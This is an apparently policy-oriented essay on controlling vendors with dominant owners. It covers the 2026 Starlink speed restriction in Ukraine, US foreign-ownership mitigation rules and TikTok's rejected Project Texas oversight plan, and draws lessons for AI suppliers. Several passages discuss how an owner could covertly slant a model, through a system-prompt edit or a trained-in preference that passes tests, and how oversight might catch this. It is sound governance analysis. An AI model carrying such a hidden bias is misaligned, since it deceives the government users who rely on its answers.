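On June 1, 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. It withheld the contract's cost, timing and length for security reasons (Defense News, 2023). The purchase covered terminals and services for Ukraine's military, probably under a US programme for Ukraine's long-term security needs (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Wins Pentagon Deal for Starlink in Ukraine*, 2023).

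The price became public ten months later, when a US official put it at $23 million for June 2023 through May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). That is about $1.9 million a month, less than a tenth of the $20 million a month Musk had said the service in Ukraine cost SpaceX. Either his figure was high or the Pentagon was paying for only part of the service, with the remaining terminals under other arrangements.

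The contract let the Pentagon, as a paying customer, specify what it wanted from SpaceX, including where terminals should work. The terms are not public, including the areas covered, which officials may change them, what notice SpaceX must give, and what happens if SpaceX objects to a use. h.ua's *Джим Гаймс пригрозив заблокувати підтримку фінансування SpaceX через обмеження Starshield в Україні* (2026) describes the arrangements for Ukraine's access as mostly classified and dependent on US consent. Because the Pentagon buys the service that Ukraine uses, a promise by SpaceX to follow the Pentagon's orders would protect Ukraine from Musk's decisions while leaving its access subject to Washington's.

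SpaceX publishes terms for the commercial service and can revise them. In 2023 they described Starlink as not designed or intended for use in offensive or defensive weapons. Musk summarized them more loosely in October 2026, writing that customers could use it for "civilian or defensive activities" but not for offensive military action. An interceptor drone that shoots down another drone would seem acceptable under his summary but not under the 2023 wording. A military that depends on the commercial service is exposed to that kind of reinterpretation.

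### Who owns and operates Starshield

Starshield, SpaceX's product line for governments, includes both a service that the US government buys by contract and a set of satellites that the government owns. The service runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites. In October 2026, Musk wrote that Starshield systems "are owned and controlled by the US government", without distinguishing the two. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, drew the distinction in a letter to Musk on November 20. Himes (2026) wrote that the Starshield service in Ukraine uses the commercial Starlink constellation, but that this "in no way" authorizes SpaceX to change the service unilaterally.

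| Arrangement | Owner of the satellites | Operator | Who has the right to limit service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial Starlink | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX, under its own terms |
| Starshield service in Ukraine | SpaceX | SpaceX | The US government, according to both Musk and Himes |
| MILNET, a Starshield network for the US military | US government | SpaceX, as contractor | The US government |

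The government-owned part is growing. By mid-2025 SpaceX had launched nearly 200 Starshield satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, according to Station HYPO (2025). MILNET will add about 480 for communications. SatNews' *U.S. Space Force and SpaceX Partner to Develop 480-Satellite MILNET Constellation* (2025) reports that the Space Force pays for MILNET and the NRO handles the purchase through a Starshield contract framework from 2021.

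Breaking Defense's *Space Force is contracting with SpaceX for new, secretive MILNET SATCOM network* (2025) describes MILNET as government-owned and contractor-operated. Ownership should give officials a much firmer legal claim to direct the satellites and to keep them if the contract ends. But SpaceX employees would still run them day to day, and the government would presumably depend on the company for replacement satellites and software updates. A vendor would have less control over an AI model in an isolated deployment than SpaceX would have over MILNET.

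### Threats that SpaceX did not carry out

Musk has also talked about withdrawing services without doing so. In October 2022 he said SpaceX could not fund Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, but the service continued. In March 2025 he wrote on X that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", then said he would never do so. That June, during a public quarrel with Trump, he said SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft NASA uses to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

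The funding warning was arguably an ordinary commercial complaint, since SpaceX was paying part of the cost of another country's defence. The Dragon threat was different because it followed Trump's threat to cancel Musk's government contracts, and it gave NASA reason to worry about a service that was working normally.

### The speed limit of October 2026

On the night of October 13, 2026, Starlink terminals on Ukrainian drones began disconnecting in flight. Ukrainian officials said the connection failed above 160 km/h, and in some cases above 80 km/h (Ravid, 2026, *Ukraine's Starlink restrictions raise suspicions of Musk, Trump retaliation*). The limit slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones, and it made strikes in occupied territory harder. Ukraine said the limit affected both the commercial service and Starshield.

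The timing made a political motive plausible. Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he and President Volodymyr Zelensky had just fallen out over a US deal to buy Russian diesel. US officials first cited a technical malfunction. White House officials told the Ukrainians that the White House had no control over SpaceX, but Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield.

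Reporters then published two incompatible accounts. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message that the service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited people familiar with the matter who said Musk had decided to impose the restrictions. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Musk had ordered the limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no such directive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026).

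Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone at the White House had ordered the slowdown. Trump denied only that he had done it himself, and added, "I don't think it was Elon." In November CNN reported that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House (Mollman 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). The accounts could be partly reconciled if someone in the White House asked for a restriction and Musk decided to impose it, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

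A purely technical fault looks unlikely, at least for the commercial service. On October 24 Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole" the previous week. This is close to an admission that the company deliberately changed the commercial service. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that existing restrictions already prevented Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- or long-range strikes.

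Somebody ordered the October limit, and service returned to normal late that month. On November 12 Zelensky said there were new speed restrictions along the front line and in occupied territory, but SpaceX denied making any changes.

### Looking for the person who gave the order

In October, nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the Starlink disruptions in Ukraine, but he declined. His office had first referred the senators' questions to the Pentagon's policy office, which replied that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Those two services oversee the contract with SpaceX, so they should be able to establish whether anyone in the government requested the change, but they have published no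 finding.

Himes's staff asked SpaceX for a briefing several times and got no substantive response. In his November letter, he asked what had changed, why, and whether a US official had directed the change. Himes, who is due to become the committee's chairman in January, warned that he would find it hard to keep supporting funding for government-owned systems that SpaceX develops. He could try to block spending through the annual intelligence bill until the company answers. Congress has imposed no such restriction, and one would hurt the Pentagon, which depends on SpaceX for launches and satellites. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report that Ukraine has been finding workarounds for Starlink and that its NATO allies want their own systems.

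If Musk acted alone, he overrode a service that the US government had bought, and the contract did not prevent it. If the White House gave the order, the government was using its own authority as the customer, and the contract may have worked as written, even though the result was bad for Ukraine. Five weeks later, members of Congress with access to classified information still could not tell which had happened. An AI contract could reduce this uncertainty by naming the officials who may order a restriction, requiring each order in writing, and giving the government its own copy of the vendor's change log.

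### Availability is easier to check than answers

Ukrainian drone crews noticed the October restriction almost at once and could measure how quickly it took effect. They needed SpaceX's records only to find out who had made the change. A government would notice just as quickly if an AI vendor closed its account. A contract that specifies who may interrupt service is therefore fairly easy to monitor, even if it is hard to enforce against a supplier the government cannot replace.

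The content of an AI model's answers is much harder to check than the messages a satellite network carries. Other people write those messages, so the recipient can use a checksum or digital signature to confirm that they arrived unaltered. An AI model writes the answer itself, which leaves the customer with no original to compare it with. Even if the Pentagon owned the servers that run Grok and had the sole right to switch them off, SpaceX could still supply an update trained to favour SpaceX's launch bids. Neither the ownership documents nor the service record would reveal the change.

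## Foreign-ownership rules for defence contractors: special security agreements, proxies and voting trusts

The US government has long limited what foreign owners can order defence contractors to do. When a foreign company buys a firm that does classified work, the Pentagon can require the buyer to accept American directors it does not control, or to hand over its voting rights altogether. These rules could not restrain Musk in the Starlink disputes because he is a US citizen. They are still the closest existing model for restraining a controlling owner, and government auditors have reviewed them since at least 1990.

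The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs companies that handle classified information. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

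### From disclosure to annual review

A company needs a facility clearance before it can see classified information. It cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company then discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The February 2026 version has nine questions, according to the trade article *FOCI and the SF-328*. A cleared company must update the form when its answers change significantly. If it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, it must tell DCSA and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence.

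DCSA next decides whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting its management or operations, and using that power could either expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The foreign interest need not have used the power yet. DCSA considers, among other things, any record of espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information, and any foreign government's stake. It examines the ultimate parent as well as the immediate owner.

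A new applicant under FOCI cannot get a clearance until DCSA has accepted measures to address it. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith. If the foreign influence comes from something other than shares, such as a large loan, the company may only have to renegotiate the loan or find other sources of income. If it comes from ownership, DCSA usually uses one of five instruments.

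Under four of the five instruments, DCSA then meets the company's security committee at least once a year. The committee's chairman also files an annual report that must describe every breach, deliberate or accidental, and any upcoming change in ownership or key staff. Under a board resolution, the simplest instrument, the board only certifies each year that the resolution is still effective.

### The five instruments

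The choice of arrangement depends mainly on how much control the foreign owner has. The table draws on the regulation and the standard terms in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, which the agency adapts to each company.

| Instrument | When DCSA may use it | Who sits on the board | Who votes the foreign owner's shares | What the owner can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | No change | The owner | Vote as a minority shareholder |
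| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | The owner's representative and at least one outside director | The owner | Take part in business decisions through its director |
| Special security agreement (SSA) | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, one or two representatives of the owner | The owner | Influence the business directly, without a majority on the board |
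| Proxy agreement | Same as for an SSA | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | The proxy holders | Approve or block a few major transactions |
| Voting trust | Same as for an SSA | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The trustees, who also hold legal title to the shares | Approve or block a few major transactions |

None of the instruments lets the owner see classified information without authorization. DCSA illustrates the board resolution with a British citizen who holds 10% of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director. The board would name the shareholder, describe the shares and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information and will not get it. For the security control agreement, DCSA gives the example of a Danish company that holds 25% of the stock and a seat on the board.

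A special security agreement (SSA) lets a foreign parent keep running most of the business. Outside directors must be US citizens who live in the country, hold security clearances and have no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. They must also outnumber the owner's representatives, according to 2023 slides from NDIA, a defence industry association. Because the owner keeps some influence, the company may need a special government finding, called a national interest determination, before it can handle top secret information or certain other highly sensitive categories. BAE Systems, Inc., the US subsidiary of Britain's largest arms company, has long operated under an SSA.

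A proxy agreement restricts the owner much more than a special security agreement does. The proxy holders exercise the owner's votes and run the company independently, and only they can elect other directors. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its assets or stock as security, merge or dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy. The company must also be able to survive as a business without its owner. Under this arrangement, it can compete for any classified contract. Leonardo DRS, a US maker of military electronics with an Italian majority owner, has operated under a proxy agreement. A voting trust is almost the same, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees.

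The penalty for a breach is similar under all five instruments. DCSA can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from bidding for or winning new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the government customer agrees. If no measure can remove the risk, DCSA revokes the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Losing its clearance could ruin a company that depends on classified work, but would be a much weaker threat to an AI vendor with hundreds of millions of private users.

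### The security committee and the company's plans

Every instrument except the board resolution requires a permanent government security committee within the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with any directors who are cleared company officers. The owner's representatives normally do not sit on it. The committee must ensure that the company promptly investigates security breaches and reports them to the government.

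The company's facility security officer, who handles security day to day, works under the committee's authority. Management can choose a new officer only if the committee's chairman agrees. At an AI vendor, an engineer who received a suspicious order could report it to a committee like this, outside the owner's chain of command.

DCSA can also require several written plans:

- A technology control plan limits which information foreign employees and visitors can reach, using measures such as badges, escorts and separate work areas.
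- An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the owner's and describes firewalls, remote administration and maintenance.
- An affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and its owner provide to each other.
- A facilities location plan helps DCSA judge whether the company is too close to its owner's offices, since the two generally cannot share an address.

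An AI vendor's communications plan would have to describe the connection through which the parent delivers new versions of a model. The parent's work in training them would belong in the affiliated operations plan. DCSA could therefore ask about both before approving the plans. But the communications plan is meant to stop classified information from reaching the owner, so an inspector could confirm that the network is fully separated and still miss a tampered update sent by the owner.

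### What the audits found

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), a summary of testimony to Congress, noted that Pentagon officials knew of no leak resulting from a special security agreement. But most of the current and former officials GAO consulted thought the policy was inadequate for the number of agreements and the amount of information at risk.

The most detailed public review is GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), the unclassified version of a report from the previous year. At the time, 54 companies operated under SSAs, proxy agreements or voting trusts, and some foreign-owned contractors worked on secret aircraft such as the B-2 bomber. GAO examined 14 companies and found that the arrangements at most of them left some risk of foreign control or unauthorized access. It did not try to determine whether anyone had obtained secrets.

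Several of those weaknesses would matter just as much at an AI vendor. The owner selected the trustees (GAO's term for voting trustees, proxy holders and outside directors), subject to the Pentagon's approval, and most SSAs let the owner dismiss any director for any reason. The Pentagon was introducing standard wording that would require its approval to dismiss a director. At two companies under proxy agreements, proxy holders were also the chief executives. They received up to $50,000 a year to protect the Pentagon's interests and more than $100,000 to run the company for its foreign owner.

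Most trustees took a narrow view of the job. They checked that the company had security policies, attended four meetings a year and left oversight of foreign visitors to the facility security officer, who generally knew little about the company's business or defence programmes. At several companies, the owner's staff made hundreds of visits. Employees were supposed to report what they discussed with these visitors, but most of the reports GAO read gave only the participants' names and the programme's title.

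A few trustees did much better. They interviewed technical staff who had met the owner's representatives, and they questioned exclusive business deals that might harm the company. In a 1993 survey, Pentagon agencies concluded that the most successful trustees had their own ways of monitoring security, while those who relied on management did worse. Directors guarding against changes to an AI model would need the same independence, including their own testers and direct access to the vendor's change logs.

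The Pentagon broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations but preferred to encourage trustees to improve. GAO wanted the Pentagon to require improvement, because some trustees had already rejected such encouragement. Nine years later, in July 2005, GAO concluded that the Pentagon could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under FOCI was sufficient, partly because it relied on the contractors to report on themselves, according to the summary in GAO's *Industrial Security*.

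The system has changed since these reviews. DCSA took over in 2019 and now offers training for outside directors, proxy holders and trustees. But inspections have become less frequent. In the mid-1990s, the rules called for a security inspection of each company under these agreements every six months. The Pentagon's guidance now generally calls for a security review of a cleared facility every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2023, DCSA completed only about a third of the security reviews it was supposed to do.

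GAO's 2026 report attributes much of this to limited resources. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security and spent $163 million. It was responsible for more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 reviews. Officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many security vulnerabilities. One of the main risks DCSA lists is companies under FOCI going more than 18 months without a review. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO a plan to revise the timing of reviews and improve its response to risks by the end of September 2027.

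DCSA recorded 815 security violations across all cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Most were cases of classified information ending up on unclassified computers, and the contractors reported most violations themselves. GAO does not count breaches of SSAs or proxy agreements separately, so the total can't be used to estimate how often owners interfere. If an owner quietly influenced a product decision, it would probably not be counted.

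There is even less evidence on duration and cost. *FOCI and the SF-328* found that DCSA publishes no figure for how long the whole process takes, and that the common estimate of six to eighteen months has no primary source. The proxy holders' pay in the 1990s gives some idea of what directors cost, but separate offices, networks and staff probably cost much more.

### The extension to unclassified contracts

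Until recently, FOCI rules applied only to companies with access to classified information. Much government AI use is unclassified, including use of the version of Grok that the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil. On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed extending FOCI disclosure to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. A company under FOCI might then have to accept restrictions before winning the contract, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*.

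*DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) reports that the change would affect up to 37,740 contractors and subcontractors. DCSA's annual FOCI caseload would rise from about 2,000 to an estimated 41,000, according to Mondaq's *Got It Covered?*, a law firm's alert. In its comments of July 6, the industry group CODSIA (2026) asked the Pentagon to expand DCSA's capacity before the final rule took effect and to make a 90-day deadline for restrictions more workable. GAO's findings support CODSIA's concern about capacity, though an industry group has reasons to want a slower rule.

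Many AI subscriptions may be exempt from the proposed rule. Clifford Chance's *DoD Proposed Rule Brings FOCI Reporting & Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* (2026) explains that the rule would generally exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official decided that a particular contract could threaten national security or compromise sensitive data, systems or processes. That official would have a good case for applying the rule to a hosted model that officers use to assess suppliers.

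The proposed definition, as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, covers more than leaks. It includes influence that could harm a contractor's ability to perform, which could easily cover an order to slant a model's answers or cut off service. But the order would have to come from a foreign interest.

### Why a US owner falls outside the trigger

Part 117 defines a foreign interest as a foreign government or its representative, a company organised under foreign law, or a person who is not a US citizen or national. A US citizen who holds all the votes in a company is therefore not a foreign interest. The foreign-ownership rules could still apply to that company if, for example, a foreign lender had power over its decisions, but DCSA would then try to limit the lender's influence, not the owner's.

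Two better-known arrangements, TikTok's security agreement and the government's golden share in US Steel, also grew out of foreign ownership.

The closest rule for domestic owners concerns access to classified information. A cleared company has to list its key management personnel, including anyone who holds a majority interest or can influence its management. DCSA can require these people to get personal clearances or let the company exclude them from access. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person does not need access and will not have it. It must also state that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts.

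Companies can use the same wording to exclude a US parent. DCSA considers a parent and its subsidiary separately, and if it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. An uncleared parent can own a cleared subsidiary if the board formally excludes the parent.

A board would struggle to make the second statement honestly about a controlling owner, who can replace directors who refuse an order. The resolution also does not limit the owner's voting rights or add outside directors. A company cannot use it for its senior management official, who has ultimate authority over its operations and must be cleared. A founder who runs the cleared company must therefore obtain a clearance or hand that role to someone else.

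Contractors must also run insider-threat programmes, but Part 117 defines an insider as a cleared person with authorized access. An uncleared owner is therefore not an insider, even if every engineer in the company takes the owner's orders.

### Musk's limited access at SpaceX

Elon Musk is the best-reported case of an owner without full access to his own company's secrets. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised executives not to seek a higher clearance for him. Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024) quotes the Journal as saying he would have had to answer questions about drug use and contacts with foreign nationals.

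Musk had a top secret clearance, but it did not cover some of the payloads that SpaceX launched or the details of its Starshield spy satellites, according to Dodds in *Elon Musk’s drug use and Putin ties has stopped SpaceX to avoid*. About 400 SpaceX employees had the access he lacked, according to Futurism. SpaceX had reason to worry about requesting more access for him, because a rejection might have forced it to add layers of security and seek special waivers, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Denied Access to SpaceX’s Biggest Government Secrets Over Drugs*.

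All four accounts rely on the same Journal report and its unnamed sources. None mentions a formal exclusion resolution, so Musk may just have lacked the extra permissions that particular programmes require. SpaceX was already looking for a secure facility where he could review highly classified material, so his access may have changed since then.

If the report is right, security rules can keep secrets from an owner whom nobody in the company can dismiss. But they did not reduce Musk's power to give orders. He remained chief executive, and two years later people familiar with the matter said he had decided to restrict Ukraine's satellite service. An owner who wants a model to favour one of his companies needs even less information, because he can give the order without knowing what the government uses the model for.

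### A founder with 80% of the votes

Suppose a US citizen founded an AI company, is its chief executive and holds 80% of its votes. The company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary to supply models to the Pentagon. The founder owns no shares in the subsidiary but still controls it, because the founder's votes elect the parent's board and the parent elects the subsidiary's. Musk has similar control over SpaceX. According to the company's filing for its share sale, holders of its ten-vote shares elect most of the board, and all voting shareholders together elect the rest. Musk can elect the entire board as long as he holds a majority of the votes in both groups. SpaceX intends to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules.

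The founder also owns a broadband company and wants the government's model to favour it when officials compare bids. The quickest way is to call the subsidiary and have someone add a sentence to the system prompt. The founder could also have the parent train the preference into the next version of the weights.

An SSA for the subsidiary would make the phone call riskier. The security committee could require its own approval for any change to the prompt, give the government a copy of the change log and have staff report contacts with the founder. But the board's composition matters. On a board of seven, with three outside directors, two company officers and two representatives of the founder, the founder's side would win four votes to three if both officers joined it. They might, since the parent would still influence their careers. On a board of five, with only one officer and one representative,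 the three outside directors would always have a majority.

A proxy agreement would make the founder's call to change the prompt almost useless. Three proxy holders would vote all of the parent's shares in the subsidiary, so the founder could no longer threaten its managers with dismissal, and its engineers could refuse the change without losing their jobs.

Neither agreement would stop the founder from having the preference trained into the model, because the training takes place at the parent, which has no outside directors or proxy holders. The subsidiary would receive a new version that might perform better on every test it ran and also favour the broadband company.

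### Dependence on the parent's updates

Under a proxy agreement, a company must be able to operate as a viable business independently of its owner. A radio subsidiary might manage this with its own factory, designs and engineers, but an AI subsidiary would struggle because it would need its parent's training data, researchers and computing power for every major new model. Even in the 1990s, GAO found that some foreign-owned contractors depended on their owners financially.

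The subsidiary could reduce this dependence by running its own servers, holding copies of the weights and software, employing its own testers and continuing to use an approved version for as long as it liked. It could then refuse a suspicious update without interrupting service. The longer it kept an old version, however, the further it would fall behind rival models and the more security fixes the software would need. The founder could also have the parent raise its prices, delay the next model or refuse to renew the licence, none of which a proxy agreement covers.

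The supply contract between parent and subsidiary may matter more than who votes the subsidiary's shares. It should require the parent to deliver each version of the AI system with training records that outside testers can examine, and to keep supplying updates on agreed terms even if the subsidiary rejects one. Access to the parent's own systems would be the hardest right to win and probably the most valuable, because without it the testers would see only the records the parent chose to send.

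The government could instead apply the proxy agreement to the founder's shares in the parent. Proxy holders with 80% of the votes could appoint a board willing to dismiss the founder as chief executive and oversee all of the company's training. But people who owed their positions to government approval would then also have power over how the company's chatbot answers the public's questions about politics and the government. That seems a worse danger than the one they were appointed to prevent, so for most purposes the agreement should cover only the subsidiary.

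### Secrets and model behaviour

The FOCI test covers more than its reputation suggests, including foreign power that could harm the performance of a classified contract. A model that gives deliberately slanted answers is performing badly, so Congress could extend the test to domestic owners without a new theory of harm.

The practice around the test mostly concerns secrecy. Part 117 makes protecting classified information DCSA's primary consideration once the agency has found FOCI, and its staff are trained to check clearances, computer systems and document handling. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* asks outside directors, proxy holders and trustees to enforce the agreement and attend quarterly meetings. Quarterly meetings would be far too infrequent for a vendor that changes its prompts every week.

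A version of the regime for AI models would need different routine checks. Inspectors would compare the running system with the approved version, question the people who had changed it and repeat a set of tests after every update. This would require new expertise, but some existing arrangements would carry over well, including the committee with its own security officer, the duty to report breaches and the yearly meeting with the government.

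### Could an owner accept such terms voluntarily?

DCSA has no clear authority to impose an SSA on a domestic founder. Part 117 lets it refuse a clearance to any company it believes poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and in principle it could use that power to press a founder into accepting limits. But the rule provides no instruments for a domestic owner, and a founder would probably challenge such a demand in court. Unless Congress changes the law, a contract is a more practical way to set those limits.

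Foreign owners agree to these terms because they want classified work and cannot get it otherwise. A US founder can get the work without accepting them, so the Pentagon would have to offer something in return or set the same condition for every vendor. The second option is more promising because the Pentagon now has Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini on one portal. If it required an independent board for the government subsidiary of any vendor with a controlling owner, a founder who refused would risk losing the business to a competitor. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so they would not need to change anything.

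The threat would be weaker against SpaceX, which also launches the Pentagon's satellites. Musk might think that the government could not risk a wider dispute. The Pentagon's AI contracts may also be too small to persuade him to accept permanent limits on his control.

A founder might accept a narrower agreement that left the parent's voting rights unchanged, covered only the government subsidiary and limited the outside directors to detecting and blocking unapproved changes. That last limit would also protect the vendor, because officials might otherwise try to use government-approved directors to make a model flatter the president or ignore the vendor's published ban on some kinds of surveillance.

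The founder should not be able to cancel the agreement at will or dismiss the outside directors without the government's consent. The agreement should also provide for financial penalties. If the Pentagon could punish the owner only by ending the contract, it would have to give up a model it relied on, and a founder could reasonably expect it to overlook a small breach.

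## TikTok: supervising an algorithm that its owner keeps updating

TikTok shows short videos to about 170 million people a month in the United States. ByteDance, a company based in Beijing, wholly owned the US service until January 2026. In 2021 and 2022, ByteDance and the US government negotiated terms that would let ByteDance keep and update the app but prevent it from secretly influencing what Americans saw. The draft went much further than a special security agreement. The government rejected it, and later lawsuits revealed how the supervision would have worked and why officials doubted it.

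*TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland*, a 2024 federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit, describes how TikTok chooses videos. A recommendation engine gathers candidate videos for each user, then scores and ranks them with machine-learning models. Software and human moderators remove videos that break the rules. Employees can also push a chosen video to more people, which TikTok calls heating, or hold one back, which it calls filtering. Like editing a chatbot's system prompt, heating requires no change to the code.

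### The agreement ByteDance offered

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. ByteDance sued, and the two sides paused the case to negotiate. ByteDance sent its final draft of the agreement on August 23, 2022. By then it had voluntarily begun to carry out parts of the plan, under the public name Project Texas.

Two witnesses explained the draft in sworn declarations, which the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reprints. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, described why the government refused it. Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who had once represented the department on the committee that reviews foreign investments, defended it on TikTok's behalf.

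The draft put the US service under a separate company, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). ByteDance would still own USDS, but the US government would have to approve its senior managers and all three of its directors. The directors could have no ties to ByteDance or the rest of TikTok, whereas a special security agreement leaves the owner some board seats. According to Simkins, the USDS directors would owe their legal duty to the US government, not to ByteDance.

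Oracle, a US cloud company, would host the service and inspect its source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers run. A change would reach American users in these steps:

1. ByteDance's engineers write the change and send it to a review centre that Oracle runs.
2. Oracle compares it with code it has already reviewed, scans it with software and reads selected parts by hand.
3. USDS and Oracle turn the approved code into a working program and test how it behaves in a closed environment.
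4. They release it from Oracle's US cloud, and ByteDance takes no part in the release.

A second firm, the source code inspector, would check that Oracle and USDS had followed the rules. TikTok would also pay for a monitor and two auditors, who would report to the government. Anyone in the scheme who discovered a possible breach would have one day to report it.

The draft dealt with the recommendation models separately from the code. USDS would control their training inside Oracle's cloud and work with Oracle to audit the results against TikTok's published policies. Every heating campaign would carry an identification number and need USDS approval before it reached US users.

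The government could also order a temporary stop to the service, a power TikTok called a kill switch. The stop would take effect within three days, and if TikTok did not comply, the government could tell Oracle to cut off users. Oracle could also suspend access on its own initiative if it found a problem in the code, and keep the service down until ByteDance fixed it.

### Could anyone have checked the code?

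On March 6, 2023, officials told ByteDance that the draft was not good enough and that the company would have to sell. One of their reasons was the amount of code, which ByteDance had put at 2 billion lines in 2022. Newman compared this with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance changed it regularly. Neither side gave a public figure for how often.

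Simkins called the comparison misleading. The 2 billion lines covered everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app, while the iPhone app alone had 18.6 million. He had set up reviews of systems at least as large, and in his experience the structure of the code mattered more than its length. The draft required Oracle to finish the initial review within 180 days, after which it would mainly have to examine changes.

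Reviewing 2 billion lines of code in three years means checking about 1.8 million lines a day, and doing it in 180 days means checking about 11 million. No team of people could read that fast, so both estimates must depend on software doing most of the checking. Automated scans are good at finding known kinds of security flaw and unexpected network connections. They would be much worse at detecting that a legitimate-looking ranking rule disadvantages one subject.

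Newman's stronger argument was that the service could be biased even if the code was clean. An employee could use heating, a feature that existed for ordinary commercial reasons, to promote videos that suited the Chinese government. His example was a US adversary invading an American ally. Videos criticising the alliance might spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because Beijing had asked for them, and the feed would look the same in each case.

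Simkins replied that USDS would approve each campaign and that the process would leave records for Oracle and the monitor to inspect. This is a fairly good answer for heating, where a person makes a decision that someone else can question, but a weaker one for the ranking models. The code review was meant to stop outsiders, including ByteDance, from covertly manipulating the engine once it was running, and Simkins himself wrote that it was not necessarily meant to examine how the algorithm made its decisions.

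### Dependence on ByteDance's engineers

The draft would have moved the service to Oracle's computers, but engineers in China would have kept writing the recommendation engine. The D.C. Circuit noted that, according to TikTok's own witnesses, ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code". USDS would have decided only whether to release what the engineers wrote. If it rejected an update, it would have had to ask the same engineers for another.

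Officials also doubted that USDS would resist pressure. Newman cited press reports that ByteDance still had considerable influence over USDS after its creation in May 2022, and that ByteDance auditors had improperly tracked journalists that year. Simkins answered that the agreement was unsigned and only partly in force, so these episodes could not show how it would have worked. He also asked why the government could not rely on Oracle even if it distrusted everyone at TikTok. Newman's declaration gives some reasons, mainly the volume of code and data, but large parts of the declaration are redacted.

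According to Newman, such agreements need a baseline of trust because officials cannot watch a company every day. He wrote that the Pentagon makes them only with foreign-owned contractors whose motive is profit, since those companies would lose money by cheating. A company controlled by a hostile state might put that state's aims first. Simkins disputed this account of Pentagon practice, saying the government had used such agreements in scores of cases despite negative intelligence about the parent company. Newman's reasoning would also apply to a domestic owner who cared more about a political cause or another business than about the vendor's profits.

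The two also disagreed about the kill switch. Newman said it covered a narrow list of breaches, such as releasing unreviewed code, and that officials could not use it merely because they suspected the algorithm. TikTok could also have contested each step. Simkins pointed out that the government alone would decide whether a breach had occurred, and said he knew of no comparable power in any similar agreement. But the kill switch would be useful only if someone detected the breach, and shutting down an app with 170 million users is so drastic that officials would probably hesitate over anything less than a crisis.

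### What the courts decided

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that banned companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to end any cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated free speech. The government defended it by citing the collection of Americans' data and the covert manipulation of what they saw.

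The evidence about data was more concrete. TikTok did not deny collecting a lot of it, and under its own draft, some would still have gone to ByteDance. Former employees had said that staff shared US users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access.

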